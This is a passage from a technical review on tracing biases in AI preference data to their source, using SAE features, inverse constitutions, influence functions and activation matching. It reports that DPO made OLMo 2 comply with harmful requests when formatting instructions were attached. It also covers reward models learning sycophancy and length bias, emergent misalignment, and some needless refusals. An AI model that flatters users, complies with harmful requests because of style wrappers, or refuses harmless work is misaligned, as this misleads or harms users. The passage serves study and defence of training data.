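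A method that predicts preferences better can also produce features that are harder to interpret. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the same kind of SAE to the choices of three AI judges. The SAE produced 18 features with reliable descriptions and AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained to predict the judges' choices reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 features extracted from it had reliable descriptions.

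### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The results therefore don't show how much annotators value correctness on such questions. The table gives two of the larger effects in each dataset, in percentage points of win rate.

| Dataset | Source of the comparisons | Two large effects |
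|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Votes by visitors to a website | Refusing the request −31; headings, lists and bold text +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | Prose instead of lists −48; concrete, practical suggestions +36 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Going along with violent or illegal requests −14; expressing uncertainty or deflecting −14 |
| PRISM | Crowdworkers from many countries | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment +44; answering only "yes" −32 |
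| Reddit | Upvotes on people's comments | Concise, direct advice +31; a long explanation or personal anecdote +29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons made for safety research | Fulfilling a harmful request −34; advice on getting away with wrongdoing −30 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Ratings by GPT-4o | Coherent, fluent language +43; a short, minimal response −34 |

Each dataset has its own SAE, so the features don't match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had an AI judge check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same properties. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. PRISM annotators disliked an informal, joking tone more than any other property the judge checked. Reddit's preference for jokes is weak, though, since a joke or one-liner in place of advice added only 3 points in the analysis of Reddit alone.

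These conflicts matter because developers often mix datasets. A mixture of LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, would reward refusals in some pairs and penalise them in others. A reward model trained on it would have to learn from context when to reward a refusal and when to penalise it, or learn some average of the two.

### Relabelling the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues examined the 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena by reading the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. The refusals in these pairs were mostly appropriate, so voters were not just harmlessly penalizing models for refusing reasonable requests. The other response often contained sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe material, and the voters nearly always chose it.

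To test whether these votes affect training, they trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the LMArena data and scored it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must rank the best response first. The model was right on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2 percent, while accuracy on the other questions stayed within the original model's margin of error.

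This is much stronger evidence than a regression weight, because the researchers changed the suspected labels and the reward model changed with them. However, swapping a label removes an example that penalised refusal and adds one that rewards it, so the gain doesn't show how much of the original problem came from those 1,000 votes. Deleting the pairs would be a cleaner test. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the reward model.

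### Compressing choices into written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the list of preferences directly. In constitutional AI, a model judges responses against a set of written principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to find a short constitution that would reproduce a given set of judgments.

Their algorithm shows a language model one pair of responses at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and prompts it for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of the proposed rules are nearly identical, so the algorithm clusters them by their embeddings and keeps one from each cluster. The language model then applies every remaining rule to the pairs, voting for the first response, the second or neither. The algorithm discards rules that are relevant to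 less than 10 percent of the pairs or that don't help recover the annotators' choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top few form the constitution.

The test of a constitution is whether a language model given it can reconstruct the labels, ideally on pairs that weren't used to write it. This works only if the model wouldn't predict the labels correctly anyway. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs labelled by people, GPT-4o agreed with most of the labels without a constitution, and adding one didn't help. Findeis and colleagues then reversed all the labels. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 percent of the labels on 65 new reversed pairs, so the constitution must have carried information about the choices.

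They also used the method to look for biases. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 18 percent of PRISM pairs but matched 72 percent of the choices in those pairs. A rule favouring overly long responses applied to 97 percent of PRISM pairs and matched 58 percent of the choices.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten preferences that each found in each of five datasets. After they controlled for length and each method's other features, 43 of the 50 SAE features predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. It tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly, while the SAE found more specific ones. When the researchers put both lists into one regression, each added predictive power, so a team could reasonably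 use both.

### What a dataset cannot measure

Neither method can find a preference if the candidate responses never differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. If every candidate reply is secular, we can't tell from people's choices who would have wanted one that draws on their faith.

In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each country over whether responses should reflect traditional or secular values. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and almost all of the English answers leaned secular. When they sampled four answers from a model, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time on average.

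They next tested how this affects training. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label each pair of candidate responses according to a fixed value, such as traditional or secular. Only the candidates changed between tests. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters expressed the intended value little better than the originals. When one model wrote four candidates together after being told to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The result held for SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method. It also supports Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for the small shifts they saw with UltraFeedback.

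When a preference is missing from a dataset's description, annotators may have had the choice and not cared, or they may never have had it. The SAE method helps distinguish these cases because it lists the differences between responses before using the labels. In Community Alignment, for instance, annotators often chose between responses that differed in whether the answer depended on the user's circumstances, but they showed almost no preference. Twelve percent of pairs differed in this way, and the difference changed the win rate by only about 1 point.

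### Correlated properties share the credit

A property can predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasises environmental sustainability loses 34 points, although about three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found a simpler explanation, which is that the annotators were probably rejecting answers that strayed from what the user had asked for. One user asked for help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of being online. Another wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the response suggested renting or buying second-hand.

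A reward model might still learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to people who ask about it. To reduce this risk, a team could add pairs in which sustainability is relevant, so that penalising the topic would lead to different choices from penalising only irrelevant mentions of it.

Two features that usually occur together can also both get credit for the same choices, because each feature has its own regression. In Community Alignment, concrete suggestions gain 36 points and cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details lose 25, but these may largely be one preference counted twice. Researchers can check for this by including both features in one regression. On LMArena, the penalty for avoiding sexual content remained after Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals, so the two were at least partly distinct.

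Asking annotators what they value doesn't establish what a preference dataset rewards. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, before rating any responses. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures designed to capture those seven qualities. But participants who prioritised a quality favoured responses from models that other participants saw as strong in it. They may have been rewarding what they said they valued, in a form that simple text measures don't detect.

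### Annotators who disagree

An average weight can also describe a preference that many annotators don't share. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over prose is one of the strongest, and also the one on which annotators differ most. The weight for prose averages −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer prose. A model trained on the pooled choices would learn to give those people lists.

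Groups of annotators can differ in how strongly they hold the same preference. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 pairs of responses that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged. They scored each trait from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait is unrelated to the choices. Wordiness scored about 0.31 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Hiring experts would probably have reduced the bias toward wordiness but not removed it.

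On other properties, people and AI judges have opposite preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured responses that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that emphasised flexibility and uncertainty, while people judging the same pairs tended to prefer the latter. A team that replaces its human raters with an AI judge should therefore describe the new labels separately, even if the prompts and responses haven't changed.

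### From the dataset to the trained model

A preference in the data may not end up in the model, for example because it is too rare. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which predicts the effects of training from the model's own features, notes that a pattern found in about 0.1 percent of the data may not noticeably change behaviour.

Training can also change behaviour in ways that no readable description of the data would suggest. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked language models to name a brand and to recommend one. For running shoes, they typically named Nike and recommended Brooks. Parikh then followed this difference through the training of three open models, using 26 product categories in which the usual recommendation differed from the best-known brand. DPO raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous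 one by 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tülu 3 8B. (When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of measuring probabilities, the change came at the later reinforcement learning stage.)

Yet the preference data hardly mention these brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs for prompts that asked for recommendations in the 26 categories. Chosen responses named the recommended brand three times, and rejected responses named it once. The search could have missed indirect associations, but a list of the dataset's preferences would probably not include one about running shoes.

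Parikh suspects the taste comes from the AI models that judged the responses. GPT-4o rated the responses in Tülu 3's data. In categories where GPT-4o's favourite brand differed from that of Tülu's base model, DPO moved Tülu 8 points toward GPT-4o's choice. This evidence is only suggestive, because Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. Still, it gives investigators a reason to record which models wrote and judged the responses, and to test those models for the same bias.

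## Using influence functions to find the comparisons behind a reward model's bias

Influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, can help find the comparisons that gave a reward model its bias, which a list of what the dataset rewards doesn't identify. They use a single trained model to estimate how it would change if it were retrained without each comparison. Measuring these changes directly would require removing the comparisons one at a time and retraining the model each time, which means 15,000 extra training runs for 15,000 comparisons.

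### The influence of one pair

Let θ be the reward model's parameters and ℓ_i the Bradley-Terry loss on pair i. The gradient of ℓ_i, written g_i, is the vector of rates at which ℓ_i changes with each parameter. Training adjusts θ to minimize the mean loss, and at the minimum, the gradients of all the pairs sum to zero.

Now give pair i a small extra weight, ε. This adds ε·g_i to the gradient of the mean loss, so the parameters shift by some amount Δθ until the total is zero again. How far they shift depends on the Hessian, H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a small shift, the new balance is

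H·Δθ + ε·g_i = 0, so Δθ = −ε·H⁻¹·g_i

The investigator also needs a quantity to track, usually the loss on a separate validation set of preference pairs. If g_val is the gradient of that loss, the shift changes it by g_val·Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

influence of pair i = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

A positive influence means more weight on the pair would raise the validation loss. Removing the pair from a dataset of n pairs amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is −influence/n.

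For a preference pair, the gradient has a simple form:

g_i = −(1 − p_i)·(∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

Here p_i is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice, and ∇r is the gradient of the reward. A pair that the model ranks correctly and confidently has a small gradient, and a pair that it ranks incorrectly tends to have a large one.

### A worked example with four pairs

Suppose a reward model has one parameter, w, and the difference in reward between two responses is w times the difference in their lengths. In each of four training pairs, one response is one unit longer than the other. Raters chose the longer response in three pairs and the shorter one in the fourth.

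The best fit gives the longer response a 3/4 chance of winning, which means w = ln 3, or about 1.10. The gradient is −1/4 for each pair where the longer response won and +3/4 for the pair where it lost, so the gradients sum to zero. Every pair has a second derivative of 3/4 × 1/4, so the mean Hessian is 3/16.

The validation set here is a single pair in which an expert chose the shorter response. Its gradient is 3/4 and its loss is 1.39. The influences are

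each pair where the longer response won: −(3/4)·(16/3)·(−1/4) = +1

the pair where the shorter response won: −(3/4)·(16/3)·(3/4) = −3

With so few pairs, we can refit the model and check the predictions:

| Change to the training data | Predicted change in validation loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one pair where the longer response won | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| Remove two such pairs | −0.50 | −0.69 |
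| Reverse the label of one such pair | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| Remove the pair where the shorter response won | +0.75 | Grows without limit |

The first prediction is close. The last one fails because the three remaining pairs all favour the longer response, so increasing w always improves the fit and w never converges. Real training stops after a few passes through the data, so the loss would stay finite, but the estimate is still likely to be poor for a pair that is the only one of its kind.

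The second row matters when a team wants to remove many comparisons at once. Adding up their separate influences ignores how removing one comparison changes the effect of removing the next. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of examples. In tests on small models, where retraining takes little compute, its estimates matched the effect of removing a group substantially better than the plain sum did.

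### The validation set defines the bias

The formula has no term for length bias. If the expert had chosen the longer response in the validation pair, the influences would be −1/3 for the three pairs where the longer response won and +1 for the other, so the calculation would flag the one pair that counteracts the bias.

An investigator has to build a validation set in which the suspected bias leads to wrong answers. To look for flattery, they would collect pairs in which the better response is less flattering. The influence scores will also depend on anything else those pairs have in common. If the less flattering responses are also more formal, training pairs that reward informality will get high scores too.

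### Making the calculation affordable

A reward model built from a language model has far too many parameters for anyone to compute and invert its Hessian. Min and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the trainable parameters in a Llama 3 8B reward model to about 42 million, but the full Hessian would still have more than 10^15 entries.

They therefore used the approximation from *DataInf* (2023), a method for models tuned with LoRA. It starts by treating the Hessian as the average of one simple matrix per training pair, built from that pair's gradient, plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. Inverting this average is hard, but inverting each simple matrix is easy, so DataInf inverts them separately and averages the results:

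H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) · Σ (I − g_i·g_iᵀ / (λ + g_iᵀ·g_i))

Averaging the inverses gives a different result from inverting the average, so this introduces an error, but the influence calculation then needs only dot products between gradients.

Storing those gradients is also difficult, because each takes up 160 megabytes and 100,000 pairs would need 15.6 terabytes. To compress each gradient, Min and colleagues shuffled its numbers, multiplied each by a random +1 or −1, divided them into 65,536 bins of equal size, and kept only the sum of each bin. They used the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. The dot product of two compressed gradients is therefore close to that of the originals, because the products of matching entries keep their correct sign, while those of mismatched entries have random signs and tend to cancel.

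Compression cut each gradient to 256 kilobytes and hardly changed how well the method detected bias. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences from them took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. A team can also keep the compressed gradients and use a new validation set to search for a different bias with little extra computation.

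### Finding planted biases

To test whether the scores find biased labels, Min and colleagues added some to a training set of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For length bias, they made the longer response the chosen one in a fifth of the pairs if it wasn't already, which reversed 6.56 percent of all labels. For sycophancy, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how sycophantic each response was from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the label when the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, which affected 4.17 percent of the labels.

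The validation sets contained 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter response, and 171 in which they had chosen the less sycophantic one. The researchers then ranked the training pairs by influence. The AUC, the chance that a pair they had reversed ranks above one they had left alone, was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Detectors based on the reward model's uncertainty or on distances between activations scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

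When the length validation set contained only pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC fell to 0.202. Reversing the original ranking would give about the same value, as in the worked example.

When few labels are bad, even a detector with an AUC of 0.80 can flag mostly good ones. The study's error rates imply that catching 80 percent of the reversed length labels would mean flagging about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, of which only about one in seven would be reversed. For sycophancy, a team would have to flag more than half the dataset. The scores are therefore better for choosing which pairs people should review first than for deleting pairs automatically.

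Min and colleagues also compared the influence scores with language models that judged which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores detected more of the reversed length labels than either judge, by 5.3 percentage points over GPT-4o and 25.6 over Gemini 1.5 Pro. For sycophancy, the margins were 14.8 and 11.9 points. The judges were shown only three example pairs, but giving Gemini up to 50 didn't improve its results. Influence scores worked well with 50 validation pairs. Both judges date from 2024, so a current model might close the gap.

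Every label reversed for length favours the longer response, so simply ranking the pairs by difference in length would find many of the reversed labels. The study's baselines didn't include this ranking, so it's unclear how much the influence calculation adds for length. The sycophancy result is lower but more impressive, because counting words can't detect flattery.

### Finding mislabelled pairs in real data

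The researchers then trained on the original labels and looked at the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence. Four annotators, including two of the researchers, chose the more helpful response in each pair without seeing the original label.

| Pairs reviewed | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
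| Top 100 for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one flagged pair, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The original annotator chose a longer answer about using an app to get a jump-start over a short suggestion to try the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

The method clearly finds bad labels more often than random sampling does, though the advantage is smaller for sycophancy. The survey doesn't show why the labels were wrong. An annotator may have chosen the long answer about the app because it was long, or because they misread the question. Of the top 100 pairs for length, 38 had correct labels, so reversing all 100 would have added 38 errors.

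### Relabelling and retraining

A high influence score only predicts what would happen if the training data changed. To test this, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the data with planted biases and retrained the reward model. Reversing 9.84 percent of the labels in the length-bias data raised accuracy from 49.9 to 64.1 percent on validation pairs where the shorter response was better, but lowered it from 44.9 to 38.1 percent on pairs where the longer response was better.

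The intervention shifted the bias in the predicted direction, but it mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two groups, rose only from about 47 to 49 percent. The reward model trained on the original labels also scored about 49 percent, so none of these models did better than guessing on the full validation set. The gain was also measured on the same pairs the researchers had used to compute the influences.

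Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, carried out a more thorough test on a Gemma 2 9B reward model. They estimated influence without a Hessian, by sampling many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data. If the copies that do better on a training pair tend to do worse on the validation set, more weight on that pair should raise the validation loss. The score is a covariance across the copies:

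score of pair i = −Cov(validation loss, ℓ_i − mean training loss)

The validation data came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each response in short, detailed and formatted versions. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, while the incorrect response has it in the Hard ones. The original reward model got 87.6 percent of the Easy comparisons right and 42.4 percent of the Hard ones, which suggests that it relied heavily on style.

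Wang and colleagues calculated a new weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, aiming to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, averaged over five seeds, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The new model relied less on style but was no better at telling which response was correct. Reweighting by length alone did far worse, so the influence scores reflected more than length.

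Tracing a side effect of the retraining gives better evidence that influence scores can explain a reward model's behaviour. Accuracy dropped by 44.1 points on Easy comparisons involving harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the correct response is to answer. The researchers looked for training pairs that might be responsible and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had fallen from 1 to 0.27. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, so the lower weights had caused about two-thirds of it. The gain on Hard comparisons stayed the same.

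The scores took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips, but a team may not have to repeat the calculation for every model. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### When the estimates fail

Influence scores become less reliable when the validation set doesn't resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues replaced their length validation set with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62. This is a practical problem because a team investigating an old dataset may have no clean pairs from the same source.

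The approximations may also get worse as models grow. The worst-case error of DataInf increases with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Nobody knows how large the actual error is in a big language model, because computing the exact influences would take too much processing power.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions worked poorly on models with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then used DataInf to find the training example with the most influence on a harmful response. When half the examples were harmful, the top-ranked one was harmful 92.5 percent of the time. That rate fell to 7.3 percent when 8 percent of the examples were harmful.

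The biased labels in the HH-RLHF experiments were even rarer, yet influence functions found them fairly well. This could be because Li and colleagues traced one response at a time, while Min and colleagues averaged the gradient over a whole validation set, which should remove much of the noise from individual gradients. If that is the reason, influence functions are better suited to tracing a general tendency than to explaining a single response.

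Li and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the Hessian contributes much. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, as DataInf does with λ. In a large model with comparatively little training data, this constant can dominate, and the influence becomes nearly a dot product of two gradients. In Li and colleagues' tests, methods that ignored the Hessian did about as well as those that estimated it. An error in the Hessian would rescale every influence equally in the four-pair example, without changing the ranking, but with millions of parameters it can change which pairs rank highest.

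The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point in the loss, which neural networks generally don't have. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that the formula then approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. Roughly, this is how the model would change if training resumed from its current parameters with the pair reweighted and with penalties for moving far from its current state. This is reasonable to measure, but it may differ from the result of retraining from the beginning without the pair.

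A bias may also not come from any small set of pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping labels at random. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between reward and length grew from 0.16 to 0.39. With half the labels swapped, the labels contained no information, so a group of raters who liked long answers could not have caused the bias. An influence calculation would still have returned a list of the 100 most influential pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes a related problem in DPO, where pairs that look neutral can pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote the responses.

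### From the reward model to the policy

Even an accurate influence score traces the bias only as far as the reward model. Removing a pair might change the scores of responses that the policy never gives, or make a small change that optimisation then amplifies. To trace the effect into the policy, one would have to calculate how the pair changes the rewards during reinforcement learning and how those rewards change the policy.

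*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the final policy would change if one sample were removed from its reinforcement learning. A sample affects the next update, all later updates, and the responses that the policy produces for those later updates. In a simulated landing task, some samples that looked harmful at the next update proved beneficial in the long run. On two simulated robots, scores that accounted for later updates had correlations of about 0.19 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for scores that ignored them. All of these correlations are low, even though the test covered only two rounds of training.

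In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer one nonsense word with another, then tested whether several gradient methods could identify the training steps responsible. The methods did over four times better than chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. When the methods were used to identify individual responses, the results varied from run to run. Researchers who use influence scores should therefore check whether gradient size alone gives the same ranking.

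DPO has no separate reward model where the trace could end, but the derivation still works with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, applied this version to 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, leaving out the Hessian. They divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately.

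Training on the pairs with the most harmful scores made the models worse at ranking new pairs, as expected. Training on the pairs with the most helpful scores improved the models at first but then caused overfitting, while the middle third gave steady gains. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the validation labels, which are subjective and imperfect too. A team that keeps only the pairs with the most helpful scores could therefore replace its raters' biases with those of whoever labelled the validation set.

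## Matching model activations to training pairs, and retraining to check

Influence scores require a gradient for every training pair. Comparing activations takes less compute and is another way to find the pairs behind a behaviour. Suppose the SFT model corrects the user about the Great Wall and the DPO model flatters them. An investigator can measure how the activations for the two answers differ, then look for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differ in the same way. They then remove the best-matching pairs, repeat the training and check whether the model flatters the user less.

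### Turning a behaviour into a vector

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applies this method to DPO. Goodfire is a company that develops tools for examining models' internals. Xiao and Aranguri pass each response through the SFT model and average the activations at one layer over the response's tokens. If h stands for this average,

behaviour vector = h(DPO model's answer) − h(SFT model's answer)

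pair vector = h(chosen response) − h(rejected response)

All of these activations come from the SFT model, even those for the answer the DPO model wrote, so the two vectors are comparable. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour vector. Movva and colleagues also subtracted one response's vector from the other's, but their vectors came from an external embedding model.

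Suppose h had only two numbers, one that rises with flattery and one that rises with length. If the DPO model's answer is much more flattering and slightly longer, the behaviour vector might be (3, 1). A pair whose chosen response is more flattering but no longer has the vector (2, 0) and scores 0.95. If the rater had picked the other response, the vector would be (−2, 0) and the score −0.95. A pair whose chosen response is only longer has the vector (0, 2) and still scores 0.32, even though its two responses are equally flattering. Averaging the behaviour vector over many prompts cancels differences that vary from prompt to prompt, but not a difference that always accompanies the behaviour.

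### A harmful habit that DPO taught

Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B refuses many harmful requests. The DPO version also refuses them when they stand alone, but it often complies if the user adds an instruction about length, tone or format. For one request, it complied in 95 of 100 samples with such an instruction and in none without it. The effect is stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

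To build the behaviour vector, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached one to three formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 responses from both checkpoints, with and without the instructions, and had GPT-5-mini score every response for harm. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful responses only from the DPO model, and only with instructions attached, and averaged the vectors for these. When they added the average to the SFT model's activations, the model complied more often with harmful requests that carried formatting instructions, but its compliance with those that didn't hardly changed. The vector therefore represents more than harmful content in general.

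They then ranked all 378,000 pairs in the DPO data. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complies with a crude or harmful request, often one with detailed instructions about style, and the rejected response refuses. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response is the refusal. They changed the data, reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and tested the new models on 120 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

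| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs, which make up 8 percent of the data, is the cleanest causal test. Without them, DPO produced much less of the behaviour. The 37 percent of harmful responses that remained must have another source, such as pairs further down the ranking. As with the relabelled LMArena votes, the extra reduction from swapping labels doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on mathematics problems.

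Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs, but whether a pair is mislabelled depends partly on what a developer wants the model to refuse. The top pairs include requests for rude humour about public figures as well as more serious material. Some of the bottom pairs reward a refusal that most people would find silly, such as declining to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme.

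The last row of the table concerns the 20 language models that wrote the responses. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of its chosen responses fell in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair involving any of the four with the highest shares. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37 percent of the dataset, so comparing the result with that of removing 8 percent isn't fair. The researchers also tried four ways of ranking the pairs, and each picked a different set of four models. The 84 percent reduction came from the best-performing set, chosen by a method that uses a pair's highest similarity to any of the 150 individual vectors instead of its similarity to their average. This result is good evidence that the choice of source models matters, but weaker evidence about which models were responsible.

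### Cheaper rankings

Xiao and Aranguri compared their activation-based ranking of training pairs with two others. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other adapted LESS, a method that compares the gradients of training examples with those of target examples. When they removed 30,000 pairs, selecting them by the activation ranking reduced the behaviour most. When they removed the smallest number of pairs they tried, both alternatives did better.

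Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the behaviour vector, for which the researchers sampled and scored about 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, so it has that cost too, but the judge needs only a description of the behaviour. Activations are therefore cheapest when a team already has clear examples of the behaviour.

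The same vectors may help a team that doesn't yet know what to look for. The researchers computed a behaviour vector for each of many ordinary prompts, compared these vectors with a sample of pair vectors, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. In one group of prompts, the DPO model complied where the SFT model had refused. Some of the matching pairs rewarded compliance, and others rewarded refusal. Other groups reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings. The researchers don't claim that this search alone would have found the effect of formatting instructions.

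### Why a similarity score can approximate influence

It isn't obvious that a match between activations should predict the effect of training. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, derives a connection between such matches and influence functions.

An ordinary influence function estimates how a training example affects the loss on some test responses. Kowal and colleagues replace that loss with v·a, where a is the model's activation on a test example and v is a direction that represents a concept, such as a probe for sycophancy. With the sign convention used for influence functions above, giving a training example slightly more weight changes v·a at the rate

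−∇(v·a_test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L

where L is the loss on the training example and H is the Hessian. They call this concept influence. To simplify it, they first replace H with the identity matrix, as some cheaper attribution methods do. Each of the two remaining gradients describes a change in the parameters. The chain rule splits each into a gradient with respect to the activations and a matrix, J, of the rates at which the activations change with the parameters. This gives

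−v · (J_test · J_trainᵀ) · g

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The matrix in parentheses describes how an update made on the training example carries over to the test example. Replacing it with the identity leaves −v·g.

The vector −g points toward activations that would make the training response more likely. As a rough substitute, one can use the difference between the activations on the training response and those on the model's own response to the same prompt:

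v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response))

This is the projection difference, a score from Anthropic's earlier research on persona vectors. Leaving out the model's own response gives v·a(training response), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter. It takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything, but it can score an example highly even if the example would teach the model nothing new.

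The derivation covers SFT. Each DPO update favours the chosen response over the rejected one, so a natural extension is to replace the model's own response with the rejected one. This gives Xiao and Aranguri's score, except that they also adjust for the length of the vectors.

Kowal and colleagues describe the simpler scores as first-order approximations of concept influence. The approximations are loose because neither matrix is guaranteed to be close to the identity. The second replacement assumes that what the model learns from a training example carries over fully to the test example, which is least plausible when the two examples are very different.

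Their experiments fit this expectation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Training on narrow faults like these can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model judge how "evil" or sycophantic the new model was.

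For the "evil" trait in Qwen, concept influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did well when the training data resembled the test prompts, as with extreme opinions, but the vector filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematical mistakes data. For sycophancy in Qwen, both concept influence and the projection difference worked better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset.

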